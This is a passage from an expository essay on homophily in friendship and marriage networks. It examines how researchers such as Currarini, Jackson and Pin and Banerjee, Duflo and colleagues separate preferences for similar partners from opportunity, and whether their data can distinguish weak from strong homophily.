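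Suppose there are four northerners and three southerners, each with 5 units of effort and a strong taste for their own type. Each northerner puts 3 units into the other northerners and has 2 left for southerners. Each southerner puts 2 units into the other southerners and has 3 left for northerners. All same-type friendships then have a quality of 1, but friendships between the types still average 17/24, or about 0.71.

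If we weight friendships by quality, 59% of a northerner's friendships are with northerners on average, compared with the 50% that random mixing would produce. Coleman's index is only about 0.17 for the northerners and 0.12 for the southerners, although everyone favours their own type as much as they can.

In a stable network, every friendship between the types must have a quality of at least 0.5. Suppose a northerner and a southerner each put 0.4 units into their friendship, so its quality is 0.4. If each moves 0.2 units into it from a friendship with another friend of the other type, its quality rises by 0.2, while each of the other two friendships loses only 0.1. Both people gain, so the network wasn't stable. Such an exchange is impossible only if at least one of the two already puts in a full unit, which gives their friendship a quality of at least 0.5.

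This result depends on weak homophily, in which people always gain something from befriending outsiders. Strongly homophilous people would gain nothing from putting their remaining effort into outsiders, so even a slight drawback would stop them. The same scarcity of similar partners would then leave them with fewer friends.

The evidence for this model is thin. Jiménez-Martínez and Melguizo-López cite data on American high-school students, in which 98% of friendships were between students of the same race. Among the sophomores, 27% of same-race pairs and 6% of mixed pairs were friends. These percentages measure how common friendships were, but Jiménez-Martínez and Melguizo-López treat them as a measure of the quality of friendships. They also call the second figure "not far below" the first, although it is less than a quarter as large.

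The marriage data that Currarini, Matheson and Vega-Redondo used to test their search model illustrate the effect of scarcity better. About 97% of the black women had black husbands, but only 26% of the Native American women, a much smaller group, had Native American husbands. These figures alone don't show that Native American women cared less about marrying within their group.

### What a small bonus needs

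A bonus of any size can separate two groups if it only has to break a tie, as it does for Wang and Wu's efficient agents. If outsiders offer something that similar partners don't, a small bonus can separate the groups only in combination with another feature of the model.

A weak preference can produce segregation through feedback. In a second paper on Schelling's model, Zhang (2004) describes how one person's move can induce others to move too. This works only if neighbourhoods are small enough for a single move to matter. If everyone in a city split evenly between two groups regarded the whole city as their neighbourhood, everyone would be content from the start and nobody would move.

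Costly search has a similar effect if people can avoid the cost by staying within their group and the group is large enough to offer nearly everything that outsiders could. Inherited patterns can keep groups separate after the preference behind them has almost disappeared, if behaviour changes more slowly than preferences. In a model with none of these features, such as the random meetings at the start of this section, a small bonus produces a small amount of sorting.

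## Can a friendship network reveal its members' preferences?

The amount of segregation in a network is a poor guide to its members' preferences, because a small bonus can separate two groups and a strong preference can leave them fairly mixed. To measure preferences, economists need other evidence, such as how many friends people have, how this number varies with the size of their group, and how friendships change over time.

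### Three explanations for the same averages

Suppose a school has equally many northerners and southerners. Every student meets 20 others and ends up, on average, with eight friends of their own type and two of the other. As in the earlier example with clubs, more than one explanation fits:

- All students have the same mild preference. They meet ten students of each type, and become friends with 80% of those of their own type and 20% of the others.
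- Nobody has a preference, and half of all meetings lead to friendship. But 12 of each student's 20 meetings take place in clubs that contain only their own type, and the other eight are random. Each student therefore meets 16 similar students and four others.
- Half of each group are strongly homophilous and refuse all outsiders, because any friendship takes some effort. The other half don't care about type. Meetings are random, and two willing students become friends 80% of the time. When a northerner meets a southerner, both are willing only 25% of the time, so 20% of these meetings lead to friendship.

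Data from a second school, where 80% of the students are northerners, would rule out some of these explanations. The table shows the average numbers of same-type and other-type friends if everyone again meets 20 people.

| Explanation | Northerner's friends | Southerner's friends |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a mild preference | 12.8 + 0.8 = 13.6 | 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4 |
| Clubs, no preference | 9.2 + 0.8 = 10 | 6.8 + 3.2 = 10 |
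| Half are strongly homophilous | 12.8 + 0.8 = 13.6 | 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4 |

If preference is responsible, members of the larger group have more friends because they meet more people they want to befriend, whereas everyone has the same number if clubs are responsible. Changes over time would also help distinguish the two explanations. Closing the first school's clubs would lower the share of same-type friendships among new students to 50% if clubs had been responsible, and leave it at 80% otherwise.

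Data on individual students can show whether all of them mildly prefer similar friends or half of them are strongly homophilous, but averages can't. In the first school, about 11% of students would have no outside friends if everyone had the mild preference, compared with about half if half were strongly homophilous.

### Counting friends in American high schools

Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), in *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship*, compared numbers of friends in this way to separate the effects of preferences from those of meetings. They used their earlier model, in which students befriend everyone they meet and preferences affect only how long they keep searching.

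The data come from Add Health, a national survey of American adolescents in the 1994–95 school year. Students in 84 schools saw a list of everyone in their school and could name up to five friends of each sex (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2010, *Supporting Information*). Two students count as friends if either named the other. Each of the 305 observations is the average for one racial group in one school. Members of larger groups have more friends. Coleman's index is low for very small and very large groups, and the fitted curve peaks at about 0.52 when a group makes up 46% of the school.

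If q is the share of a student's meetings that are with their own type, the best number of friends is

t = (a/c)^(1/(1−a)) · [γ + (1 − γ)q]^(a/(1−a))

As before, γ is the cross-type discount, c is the cost of searching, and the exponent a determines how quickly additional friends lose value. Nobody can observe c, but it cancels out when one compares two groups in the same school. The number of friends reveals γ because it depends strongly on q when γ is low and hardly at all when γ is close to 1.

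The meeting bias β, which is 1 if meetings are random, then follows from how far q exceeds the group's share of the people searching.

Currarini and colleagues tried many combinations of values and kept the values that fitted best, including an a of 0.55. The last two columns of the table follow from their estimates.

| Group | γ | β | Own-type meetings if the group is half of those searching | Extra friends if all meetings, instead of half, are with own type |
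|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.90 | 7 | 91% | 6% |
| Black | 0.55 | 7.5 | 91% | 37% |
| Hispanic | 0.65 | 2.5 | 76% | 27% |
| White | 0.75 | 1 | 50% | 18% |

So black students value a friend of another race 55% as much as a black friend, while Asian students value one 90% as much as an Asian friend. Asian students' friendships are still quite segregated, which in the model results from whom they meet. The evidence that some preference exists is strong, since setting every γ to 1 (no preference) makes the sum of squared errors almost four times as large. But the estimates for black and Hispanic students don't differ significantly, and neither do those for Asian and white students.

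The estimates of meeting bias are less reliable. White students have no meeting bias in the table, but when Currarini and colleagues estimate β separately for each race, it is 2.1 for white and Asian students, 3.4 for black students and 1.3 for Hispanic students. They consider these figures less accurate because this method ignores how the groups' meetings depend on each other.

It is also unclear how much of the meeting bias reflects opportunity rather than preference. Students choose which clubs to join and which parties to attend, so their preferences can affect whom they meet. Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore underestimate preferences, and note that homophily is higher in schools with more clubs and sports. They also suggest that the category "Asian" may be too broad. If Korean students prefer other Koreans to both Chinese and white students, their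 preference may hardly show in data that group Korean and Chinese students together.

Meeting biases are significantly higher in schools with more than 1,000 students. Currarini and colleagues take this as some support for smaller schools, since large ones offer more opportunities to self-segregate. The University of Michigan press release *The bigger the group, the smaller the chance of interracial friendship* (2013) reports that Siwei Cheng and Yu Xie also found fewer interracial friendships in larger schools, in data on 4,745 students. Cheng and Xie emphasise that the size of a community affects whether people can find the friends they prefer. For example, a black student who wants a black friend who plays chess is more likely to find one among 2,000 students than among 200. On this reading, the effect of school size requires both preference and opportunity, and a model that attributes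 it to only one of them will be misleading.

### Do the estimates rule out strong homophily?

Currarini and colleagues searched only for γs between 0.40 and 1, so they never tested strong homophily (γ = 0), and all their estimates had to be well above 0. When they split the schools by size or by the income of the surrounding county, the best-fitting γ for black students was 0.40 in large schools and in high-income counties. Because 0.40 was the lowest value they allowed, the true best fit may be lower.

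Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with strong homophily in all students. With an a of 0.55, strongly homophilous students who met their own type in only 10% of meetings would have 6% as many friends as those who met only their own type. In the data, students whose group makes up 10% of a school have about 74% as many friends as students whose group makes up all of it. Strong homophily would fit better with a lower a, because students who meet many similar people would then stop searching sooner. With an a of 0.2, the predicted figure rises from 6% to 56%.

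A more direct objection is that in 48 of the 305 groups, members had no same-race friends. These groups made up about 1% of their school on average. If their members had valued only same-race friends, they would have had no reason in this model to spend time making friends of other races.

However, some students may be strongly homophilous even if most are not. If a were 0.5, the number of friends would be proportional to γ + (1 − γ)q, which equals q for strongly homophilous students (γ = 0) and 1 for students with no preference (γ = 1). A group in which 45% were strongly homophilous and 55% had no preference would therefore average 0.55 + 0.45q, the same as if everyone had a γ of 0.55. With the estimated a of 0.55, the two cases still give almost the same average. Currarini and colleagues warn that their interpretation assumes all students of a race behave alike. Their figure for black students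 could reflect a moderate discount that everyone applies, or a mix of strongly homophilous students and students with no preference.

### Friends of friends

People often meet through mutual friends. Network researchers call it triadic closure when two people with a friend in common become friends, completing a triangle. Currarini and colleagues' meeting bias includes the effects of triadic closure.

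Triadic closure can spread homophily from old friendships to new ones. Suppose two groups are equally large and 75% of everyone's friends are of their own type. A northerner's friend of a friend is then a northerner with probability

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

because a southerner's southern friends lead back to the south, while the southerner's northern friends do not. If people befriend these friends of friends without regard to type, 62.5% of their new friendships will be with similar people. This is more than the 50% they would have from random meetings, but less than the 75% they already have. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) analyses several standard network models and finds that triadic closure can indeed reduce segregation.

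The effect can reverse if people also prefer similar friends. Suppose they accept every similar person they meet and a third of the others, which would produce the original 75% from random meetings. When they meet friends of friends, the same rule gives 62.5 similar friends for every 12.5 others, or 83% similar. If people then meet through these new friendships, the share rises to 89%, although their preference has not changed.

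*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) shows how large this amplification could be in Facebook networks at American colleges. At Amherst, the classes of 2008 and 2009 were about the same size, and Coleman's index for the class of 2008 was 0.85. Reaching that value would require a bias of about 12 to 1 in favour of one's own class if no friendships came through mutual friends, but only 2 to 1 if all of them did.

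A single snapshot of a network gives little indication of how much of it is due to community structure and how much to triadic closure. *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (2021) proposes a statistical method for separating the two. The method relies on assumptions about how each process works, which the paper describes as mild.

### Why one picture of a network may not be enough

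In one widely used class of models, a single network provides no information about who meets whom. *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation* (Mele and Zhu, 2015) describes Mele's version. People meet in pairs and decide whether to form, keep or end a friendship. Their utility depends on each friend's type, how popular their friends are, and how many friends they have in common. Random shocks also affect each decision. In the long run, the probability of any particular network depends on these utilities but not on how often each pair meets.

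Suppose that whenever two people meet, there is a 60% chance that they will be friends until their next meeting and a 40% chance that they won't. One pair meets every day and another meets once a year. In the long run, each pair is friends 60% of the time, although the daily pair's friendship starts and ends more often.

Meeting bias therefore cannot cause long-run homophily in such a model, so a researcher who fits the model to one network will attribute all of the homophily to preferences. In the model of Currarini and colleagues, by contrast, friendships never end, so whom people meet permanently affects who their friends are.

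Surveying the network twice helps. Suppose pairs who meet often are certain to meet between the two surveys, and other pairs have a 10% chance of meeting. Among pairs who weren't friends in the first survey, 60% of those who meet often will be friends in the second, compared with 6% of the others.

Friendships that end can also provide evidence about preferences. *Best Friends Forever* (2010) used two waves of Add Health and found that interracial friendships were less stable than same-race ones, even after accounting for schools' racial composition and friends' similarity in attitudes and behaviour. This suggests a preference for same-race friends, since the friends had already met. But interracial friends may also have seen less of each other, for instance because they lived further apart.

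### Classrooms in Brazil

Alvarez, Pinto and Ponczek (2026), in *Homophily in preferences or meetings*, used changes over time to estimate both preferences and meetings. They studied 1,589 third- and fifth-graders in 161 classrooms in Recife, Brazil, in the middle and at the end of the 2014 school year. The children named the classmates they would study, talk or play with. Two children of the same sex were about 19 percentage points more likely to be friends than a boy and a girl were.

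One model, which extends Mele's, repeatedly selects a pair of children at random, and one of the two decides whether to name the other as a friend. The probability of selecting a pair depends on how alike the children are and whether they are already friends.

Even with two surveys, separating preferences from meetings requires a further assumption. Alvarez and colleagues used the alphabetical class list, which they expected to affect who works with whom in class, and assumed that it does not affect whom children like. Each additional place between two children on the list made them 0.2 percentage points less likely to be friends. The assumption fails if children whose surnames are close together alphabetically also tend to share a background that the data don't include.

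According to the estimates, children strongly prefer friends of their own sex. Ignoring the effects of mutual and indirect friendships, a child accepts about 74% of randomly selected classmates of the same sex and about 17% of those of the opposite sex. The estimated meeting process favours mixed-sex pairs, but a second estimation method did not confirm this.

Alvarez and colleagues then used the model to simulate what would happen if children met at random, and what would happen if they had a 50% chance of accepting each other regardless of who they were. The first two columns of numbers show their results. The last column is a rough calculation from those results for a class of five girls and five boys.

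| | Same-sex pairs' extra chance of friendship | Share of possible friendships that exist | Same-sex share of friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 18.6 points | 17.9% | 70% |
| Model as estimated | 15.8 points | 8.4% | 91% |
| Random meetings | 22.2 points | 16.4% | 78% |
| Random acceptance | 8.8 points | 12.0% | 63% |

Alvarez and colleagues measure homophily by the gap in the first column of numbers. Making meetings random increases this gap, while making acceptance random nearly halves it. The pattern is similar for cognitive skills, so they conclude that preferences matter more than meetings in these classrooms.

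This conclusion seems right, but the finding that random meetings don't reduce homophily depends on the measure. Random meetings almost double the number of friendships, which widens the gap in percentage points even though the same-sex share falls from 91% to 78%. The estimated model also produces fewer than half of the friendships in the data, so these comparisons start from a baseline that isn't very accurate.

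Some homophily remains even if acceptance is random, partly because the simulation starts with the friendships that children already had in the middle of the year. Many of these survive because there are only 76 opportunities to change a friendship, while a class of ten has 90 possible friendships, counting each direction separately.

Alvarez and colleagues also simulate tracking, in which schools group children by cognitive skill. Children benefit at first because they meet more classmates they like, but this benefit almost disappears by the end of the year.

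### How a coefficient becomes a bonus

Alvarez and colleagues and Mele use random-utility models, in which a person forms a link if its value is greater than a random shock. Pelican and Graham (2022), in *An optimal test for strategic interaction in social and economic network formation*, give a general version. In the simplest case, i's net gain from a link to j is

Aᵢ + Bⱼ + b · 1{same type} + network benefit − shock

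Here Aᵢ measures how sociable i is, and Bⱼ measures how attractive j is to everyone. The network benefit might be the value of having friends in common. Pelican and Graham allow a separate term for every combination of two groups, so the preference can differ between groups.

The coefficient b is the bonus of weak homophily. If the shocks follow a logistic distribution, as these models usually assume, one can calculate b from the odds of a link. Among the American sophomores mentioned earlier, 27% of same-race pairs and 6% of mixed pairs were friends. The odds of friendship are 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 for same-race pairs and 0.06/0.94 = 0.064 for mixed pairs, a ratio of 5.8. If nothing else differed between the pairs, b would be the natural logarithm of 5.8, or about 1.8. This number measures the bonus only relative to the typical size of the shocks, and it reflects preference alone only if every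 pair had the same opportunity to become friends.

An additive bonus cannot represent strong homophily, because an outsider's other qualities, such as a high Bⱼ, still count in full. Logistic shocks can also be arbitrarily large, so every link has a positive probability. Even if a link to an outsider is worth −10, it forms with a probability of about 0.005%. In a school with 500 students of each type, there are 250,000 mixed pairs, and about 11 of them would still be friends. To fit a network without any mixed friendships, the model would need an infinitely large penalty for outsiders, so it can represent strong homophily at most as a limit.

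Even this limit differs from the strong formula, which makes outsiders worth zero, not minus infinity. Random shocks would still lead a strongly homophilous person to link to a few outsiders, but it would make no difference how attractive these outsiders are. A better test for strong homophily would therefore be whether outsiders' qualities matter. One could estimate

[γ + (1 − γ) · 1{same type}] · v − cost − shock

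where v combines everything that makes j a good friend. The usual additive models can't estimate γ because they assume that v counts equally for everyone.

The Brazilian study contains one estimate of this kind. Children gain 1.18 more from naming a classmate of the same sex if that classmate also names them. For a classmate of the other sex, the extra gain is 1.18 − 0.73 = 0.45. The credible interval for the −0.73 difference runs from −2.40 to 0.95, so the result is compatible with no reduction or with one much larger than the estimate.

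### Similarities that nobody recorded

People may also choose friends for characteristics that are missing from the data. Suppose type has no effect on friendship, but taste in music does. Among northerners, 80% like folk and 20% like rock, while among southerners the shares are reversed. People become friends with 30% of those who share their taste and 10% of those who don't. Two people of the same type share a taste 68% of the time, and two people of different types 32% of the time. So 23.6% of same-type pairs and 16.4% of mixed pairs become friends. A researcher who doesn't know people's taste in music would estimate a bonus of about 0.45 for similar types, although the true bonus is zero.

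Controlling for more characteristics helps, but researchers can control only for those in their data. Mayer and Puller (2007) found that race strongly predicted Facebook friendships on American campuses even after they accounted for socio-economic background, ability and college activities. That makes a preference about race more plausible, but part of the remaining effect could still come from unrecorded similarities, such as taste in music.

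*Identification and Estimation of Network Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Zeleneev, 2026) uses the network to find people with the same hidden characteristics. In the example, one would look for a northerner and a southerner whose links to everyone else follow the same pattern after accounting for type. Both probably like folk. If other northerners befriend the two equally often, type has no effect. The method needs people who differ in type but not in hidden characteristics, so it would fail if all northerners liked folk and all southerners liked rock.

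Zeleneev also assumes that, given people's characteristics, one friendship does not affect another. This rules out triadic closure, where having a mutual friend makes two people more likely to become friends. Dano and colleagues allow for it by following the same pairs over time. If two people are more likely to become friends after they acquire a mutual friend, a constant similarity between them cannot explain the increase. The distinction matters for policy because a temporary programme that brings people together can have lasting effects if mutual friends sustain new friendships, but generally won't if hidden similarity explains the clusters.

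Even several observations of a large network may contain little information of this kind. In one example, the comparisons that the method needs become so rare as the network grows that the estimate never converges to the true value. In another, where people with very different hidden characteristics never link, the estimate does converge. The method also doesn't explain the constant part of a pair's attraction. If two neighbours are always more likely to link than two strangers, this may be because they like each other's company or because they meet more often.

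## What do choices of spouses, dates and partners show?

Data on friendship networks show who became friends, but rarely who turned whom down. Marriage advertisements and dating sites often record both choices and rejections, so researchers can see whom people chose from a known set of options. If people accept outsiders who are attractive enough in other ways, their homophily is a bonus for similarity, and its size is how much more attractive an outsider must be to be accepted. If they reject outsiders no matter what else those outsiders offer, their homophily looks strong.

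Suppose each extra year of a suitor's schooling makes a family 3 percentage points more likely to reply, and being from the family's own caste makes a reply 12 points more likely. A suitor from another caste then needs four more years of schooling than one from the family's caste to have the same chance of a reply. Economists call this an exchange rate between caste and schooling.

The additive models described earlier produce an exchange rate even if the preference is strong, so the rate can mislead. Suppose a family replies to 40% of suitors from its own caste, favoring the more educated, and to none from other castes. A model that adds up points for caste and schooling will give about 40 points to caste and a few to each year of schooling, which wrongly implies that enough schooling could make up for caste. It therefore helps to check whether people ever accept outsiders and, as with friendships,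 whether they care how good those outsiders are.

### Caste in Bengali marriage advertisements

Middle-class families in West Bengal often look for a son-in-law or daughter-in-law through newspaper ads. For *Marry for What?* (2013), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues interviewed 783 families who had advertised in a large Bengali newspaper between October 2002 and March 2003, 506 looking for a groom and 277 for a bride. Most of the prospective brides and grooms lived in Kolkata, and about 85% had at least a bachelor's degree.

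Each family told the interviewers which of the received letters it planned to follow up. The researchers copied up to five of these letters and up to ten of the others. They excluded advertisements with a phone number, so the letters contained nearly everything the family knew about a candidate at that stage. "Caste" here means the narrow community within which people traditionally marry. A broad group such as the Brahmins contains several of these communities.

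Other things being equal, families looking for a groom were 13 percentage points more likely to follow up a letter from their own caste, and families looking for a bride were 17 points more likely. The table shows what, based on the study's linear estimates, would make up for belonging to another caste.

| Family looking for | Quality | Amount that makes up for another caste |
|---|---|---|
| A groom | Education | Slightly more than the step from a bachelor's to a master's degree |
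| A groom | Predicted income | 50% more |
| A bride | Education | About the step from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate |
| A bride | Skin tone | 3.4 shades lighter |
| A bride | Looks | 3.2 times the step from "decent-looking" to "very beautiful" |
| A bride | Predicted income | About nine times as much |

Some of these amounts differ from the paper's own summary. Banerjee and colleagues write that brides' families would accept a groom with no education from their own caste as readily as one with a master's degree from another caste. This roughly matches their logit estimates, but in their linear estimates the degree is worth 22 points and a shared caste only 13. Banerjee and colleagues also write that a shared caste is worth twice as much as the difference between a decent-looking and a very beautiful bride, but both sets of estimates imply about three times as much.

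A bride's looks alone can't make up for a difference in caste, because the scale stops at "very beautiful", but a doctorate would be enough. One quality's failure to compensate for type is therefore weak evidence of strong homophily, since another quality, or several together, may compensate for it.

The preference seems to be about caste itself. It hardly changes when Banerjee and colleagues account for signs of a family's culture, and belonging to the same broad caste group adds almost nothing once they account for the narrow caste. Families who wrote to other castes found spouses of similar quality to everyone else's, so writing to another caste doesn't seem to signal a hidden flaw. Families also mostly prefer a similar caste and show little interest in marrying into a higher one.

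### Small bonuses or flat refusals?

An average gap of 13 percentage points can result from very different preferences among families. Families looking for a groom planned to follow up 34% of their letters, and two thirds of the letters that mentioned caste came from their own caste. If the gap is 13 points, they planned to follow up about 38% of the letters from their own caste and 25% of the others. These averages could arise if every family moderately favored its own caste, or if one third of families refused all other castes and two thirds ignored caste.

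Banerjee and colleagues therefore estimated how the preference for one's own caste varies between families. About a third showed no such preference, and the share was 40% among those looking for a groom. This rules out an equal bonus for everyone, but doesn't show how many families refuse outsiders altogether. One of their two methods assumes that the bonus follows a bell curve, so it can't represent a separate group of families that always refuse. The other estimates a bonus for each family from at most 15 letters, of which about five would come from other castes. A family that follows up a quarter of such letters has a 24% chance of rejecting all five, so many families will appear to refuse all outsiders by chance.

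About 10% of the families asked in their advertisements for someone from their own caste only. Among those looking for a groom, the logit estimate of their additional preference for their own caste is very large, and its margin of error is larger still. Logit models produce such estimates when a group almost never chooses an outsider. These families are the best candidates for strong homophily in the study, although a very large bonus would look the same in the data.

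A third of the families looking for a groom and a quarter of those looking for a bride advertised "caste no bar". By the linear estimates, they still favoured their own caste by about 8 and 11 points respectively. They did consider outsiders, but most of the average preference for their own caste remained.

### Would marriages look different if everyone refused outsiders?

Banerjee and colleagues used their estimates to simulate marriages among all 22,210 people in the advertisements. In Gale and Shapley's procedure, each man first proposes to the woman he likes best. Each woman keeps her best offer so far, and rejected men move on to their next choice until no more proposals are possible, which produces a stable matching. Banerjee and colleagues then repeated the simulation with caste removed from the preferences, and again with only same-caste marriages allowed.

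| | Couples of the same caste | Correlation between spouses' ages | Correlation between spouses' education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual marriages | 69% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Simulation with estimated preferences | 93% | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Simulation ignoring caste | 20% | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Simulation with same-caste marriages only | 100% | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The last row shows what would happen if everyone refused outsiders. The results are almost the same as in the simulation with a finite bonus, so in this market even a complete record of marriages would be little help in telling whether the preference was weak or strong.

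This is because people give up very little by marrying within their caste. Each caste contains a similar mix of men and women, so most people can find someone in their own caste who is about as educated and attractive as the best outsider they could marry. Families therefore seldom face a choice that would show how much they would give up for caste. In the simulated marriages, Banerjee and colleagues find no significant difference in quality between the spouses of people who married inside and outside their caste. But the ranges for these differences are wide. For a husband's education, the range runs from almost two levels lower to almost two levels higher on a seven-level scale, so the study can't rule out that people give up a substantial amount to marry within their caste.

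The theoretical model in *Marry for What?* represents a simple preference for one's own caste as a discount on the value of partners from other castes, not a bonus for partners from the same caste. The discount can't reduce that value to zero, so the model excludes strong homophily by assumption.

The simulation predicts too many same-caste marriages, partly because about 20% of the actual marriages were "love marriages" that the couples arranged themselves. Some choices aren't explained by the recorded characteristics. The prediction is 93% if these choices are errors in the data, but 49% if they reflect genuine tastes, such as liking a particular letter. The same bonus produces much less sorting when people also differ in their other preferences.

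### Race on a dating site

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, followed 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego who used the same dating site in 2003. The researchers excluded people looking for casual relationships. The site recorded whose profiles users opened and whom they then e-mailed. Men sent an e-mail after 13% of views and women after 8%.

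Hitsch and colleagues take an e-mail as a sign of what a user wants. Their estimates would be distorted if users avoided attractive people because they expected rejection, but whatever their own looks, users were more likely to write to people with more attractive photos. Accounting for the chance of a reply also barely changed the results.

Students at the University of Chicago rated the photos users had posted. One unit of looks is one standard deviation of a single student's ratings. Dividing the estimated effect of ethnicity by the effect of one unit of looks gives the following exchange rates for white users.

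| White user | Ethnicity of the other person | Extra looks that make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Hispanic | 0.5 units |
| Man | Asian | 0.9 units |
| Man | Black | 1.5 units |
| Woman | Hispanic | 1.0 units |
| Woman | Black | 1.3 units |
| Woman | Asian | 2.7 units |

One unit is a large difference, because the students often disagreed and averaging their ratings pulled the scores together. The gap between the least and the most attractive of a hundred men is roughly 2.7 units, calculated from how much the students agreed. An exchange rate of this size is finite, but hardly any two real candidates differ enough in attractiveness to test it.

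Higher income compensates even less for a difference in ethnicity. The estimates imply that a white woman who earns $50,000 would prefer a white man with the same income to an otherwise identical Hispanic man with any income up to $200,000. The estimates for high incomes are imprecise because few users reported earning more than $100,000.

Users do sometimes write to people of other ethnicities. In a companion paper, *What Makes You Click?*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) calculate that a typical woman has a 15.5% chance of writing to a typical man of her own ethnicity after opening his profile. For a white woman viewing an Asian man's profile, the chance is about 12 percentage points lower, at 3 or 4%. White women as a group therefore don't refuse all Asian men, although many individuals might.

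Both papers have the same limitation as the caste study. Their models give looks and income the same weight whatever the other person's ethnicity, so they can't show whether white users choose carefully among outsiders or are indifferent between them. The results for other ethnic groups are much less precise. Members of minorities who strongly prefer their own group may also have joined a different site, as Hitsch and colleagues point out.

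### What users said and what they did

The site also asked users about their preferences. Among men, 80% said that a partner's ethnicity didn't matter to them, and 17% said that they wanted someone of their own. The first group showed no ethnic preference in whom they wrote to. The second group were about 11 percentage points less likely to write to a woman of another ethnicity. Since a typical man has a 19% chance of writing to a typical woman of his own ethnicity, men in the second group still have about an 8% chance of writing to one of another ethnicity, so even they don't generally refuse women of other ethnicities.

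An average over all the men would suggest a slight preference that few of them have. Their survey answers predicted their behaviour well, but the women's answers were much less informative. About 55% of the women said that ethnicity didn't matter and 42% wanted a partner of their own ethnicity, but both groups were about 8 percentage points less likely to write to a man of another ethnicity.

The data on e-mails may still understate the preference, because users first saw a list with short descriptions and, in many cases, small photos. If a user never opened an outsider's profile, the data don't record a choice about that person. Elizabeth Bruch, Fred Feinberg and Kee Yeun Lee have built a model that includes these earlier stages, using millions of decisions about whom to search for, screen out, click on and contact, according to *Bruch, Feinberg, and Lee model mate choice using data from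 online dating*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research. Such data could identify people who rule out all outsiders first and only then weigh other qualities.

Dating sites also change whom people can meet. *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2025) uses sudden changes in the local popularity of dating platforms to estimate the platforms' effect on who marries whom. These changes seem to come from marketing campaigns when the platforms launched. The method assumes that marriages in different places would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Unlike a record of clicks on one site, it addresses the role of opportunity.

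### Speed dating

Speed dating removes most of the meeting bias because the organisers decide who meets whom. In a 2008 study, Raymond Fisman and three colleagues used speed dating events with randomly assigned partners to measure racial preferences. Banerjee and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of a preference for one's own race, but Hitsch and colleagues say that its same-race estimates were not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small. They add that it was also too small to control for any quality except looks. The study is therefore better evidence on whether a same-race preference exists than on what could outweigh it.

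Another, more basic problem with exchange rates is that people disagree about who is attractive. Herrenbrueck, Xia and colleagues (2018) analysed data from a speed-dating experiment and found that attraction depends mostly on who is judging and tends to be mutual. If Ana turns down an outsider whom most people find very attractive, she may be refusing him because he is an outsider or because she doesn't find him attractive. A test of strong homophily therefore needs outsiders whom the person choosing finds attractive.

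### Is similarity more important in close relationships?

A person might enjoy working with outsiders but want a spouse or best friend of their own type. The evidence from schools is mixed. The study by Kretschmer and colleagues mentioned earlier found greater homophily in close ties than in loose ones for gender, ethnicity, religion and socio-economic status.

McMillan (2022), in *Strong and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks*, studied 153 networks from rural communities and small cities in Pennsylvania and Iowa. Students could name two best friends and five other friends in their grade. In mostly white networks, there was racial homophily among other friends but not among best friends. As networks became more diverse, homophily increased among best friends and decreased among other friends. Gender mattered for both kinds of friendship, but more for other friends.

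Kretschmer and colleagues suggest how looser ties could be more homophilous. Students may start talking because they look similar, but they need shared interests or compatible personalities to become close. When a student befriends someone who looks different, the two probably already have those things in common, so their friendship may be more likely to deepen.

Close ties can be more homophilous than loose ties even if the bonus for similarity is the same for both. Suppose similar and dissimilar people are equally common, and the value of dissimilar people as friends follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Similarity adds 0.5. If people accept anyone worth more than 0 as an acquaintance, but only those worth more than 2 as a close friend, 58% of acquaintances and 75% of close friends will be similar. The same bonus makes more difference when people are choosier.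 Kretschmer and colleagues argue that a difference in homophily between close and loose ties allows firm conclusions about preferences, but this is true only if their statistical model correctly describes how people's other qualities vary.

### Choosing partners in the laboratory

Experimenters can control what each partner offers, which is difficult on a dating site. They also need to distinguish between choosing someone and treating them well. In a 2016 experiment by Sergio Currarini and Friederike Mengel, subjects could choose partners by group, which measures whom people want to interact with. Work by Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr in 2006 concerned what Wang and Wu describe as a preference for favouring members of one's own group. A person can share money more generously with their own group and still choose the most productive partner from any group, so we can't infer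 the size of the bonus from evidence of favouritism.

Wang and Wu propose an experiment that would observe both whom subjects choose as partners and how they treat partners compared with non-partners. Subjects would first tell each other how they intend to play a game, and would become partners only if both agreed.

With some additions, the same experiment could distinguish weak from strong homophily. Suppose a similar partner offers a subject a payoff of 4, and the experimenter gradually raises an outsider's offer. A subject with a bonus of 3 switches when the offer passes 7, while one with a cross-type discount of 0.5 switches when it passes 8. If the similar partner's offer then rises to 8, these thresholds become 11 and 16. A strongly homophilous subject never switches. But if the experimenter can offer at most 40, refusing every offer in the first round doesn't prove strong homophily,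 because a subject with a bonus of 36 or more would do the same.

A cheaper test would offer the subject only outsiders. Suppose one outsider offers 5 and another offers 10, and the subject can pay a fee to get the better one. A subject who adds a bonus for insiders, whatever its size, will pay up to 5, because neither outsider brings the bonus. A subject who discounts outsiders by 0.5 will pay at most 2.50, and a strongly homophilous subject will pay nothing. This test doesn't require enormous offers, but subjects must care about more than the money they take home. It would presumably work better with a shared task and real groups, such as castes, than with cash and groups the experimenter has just invented.
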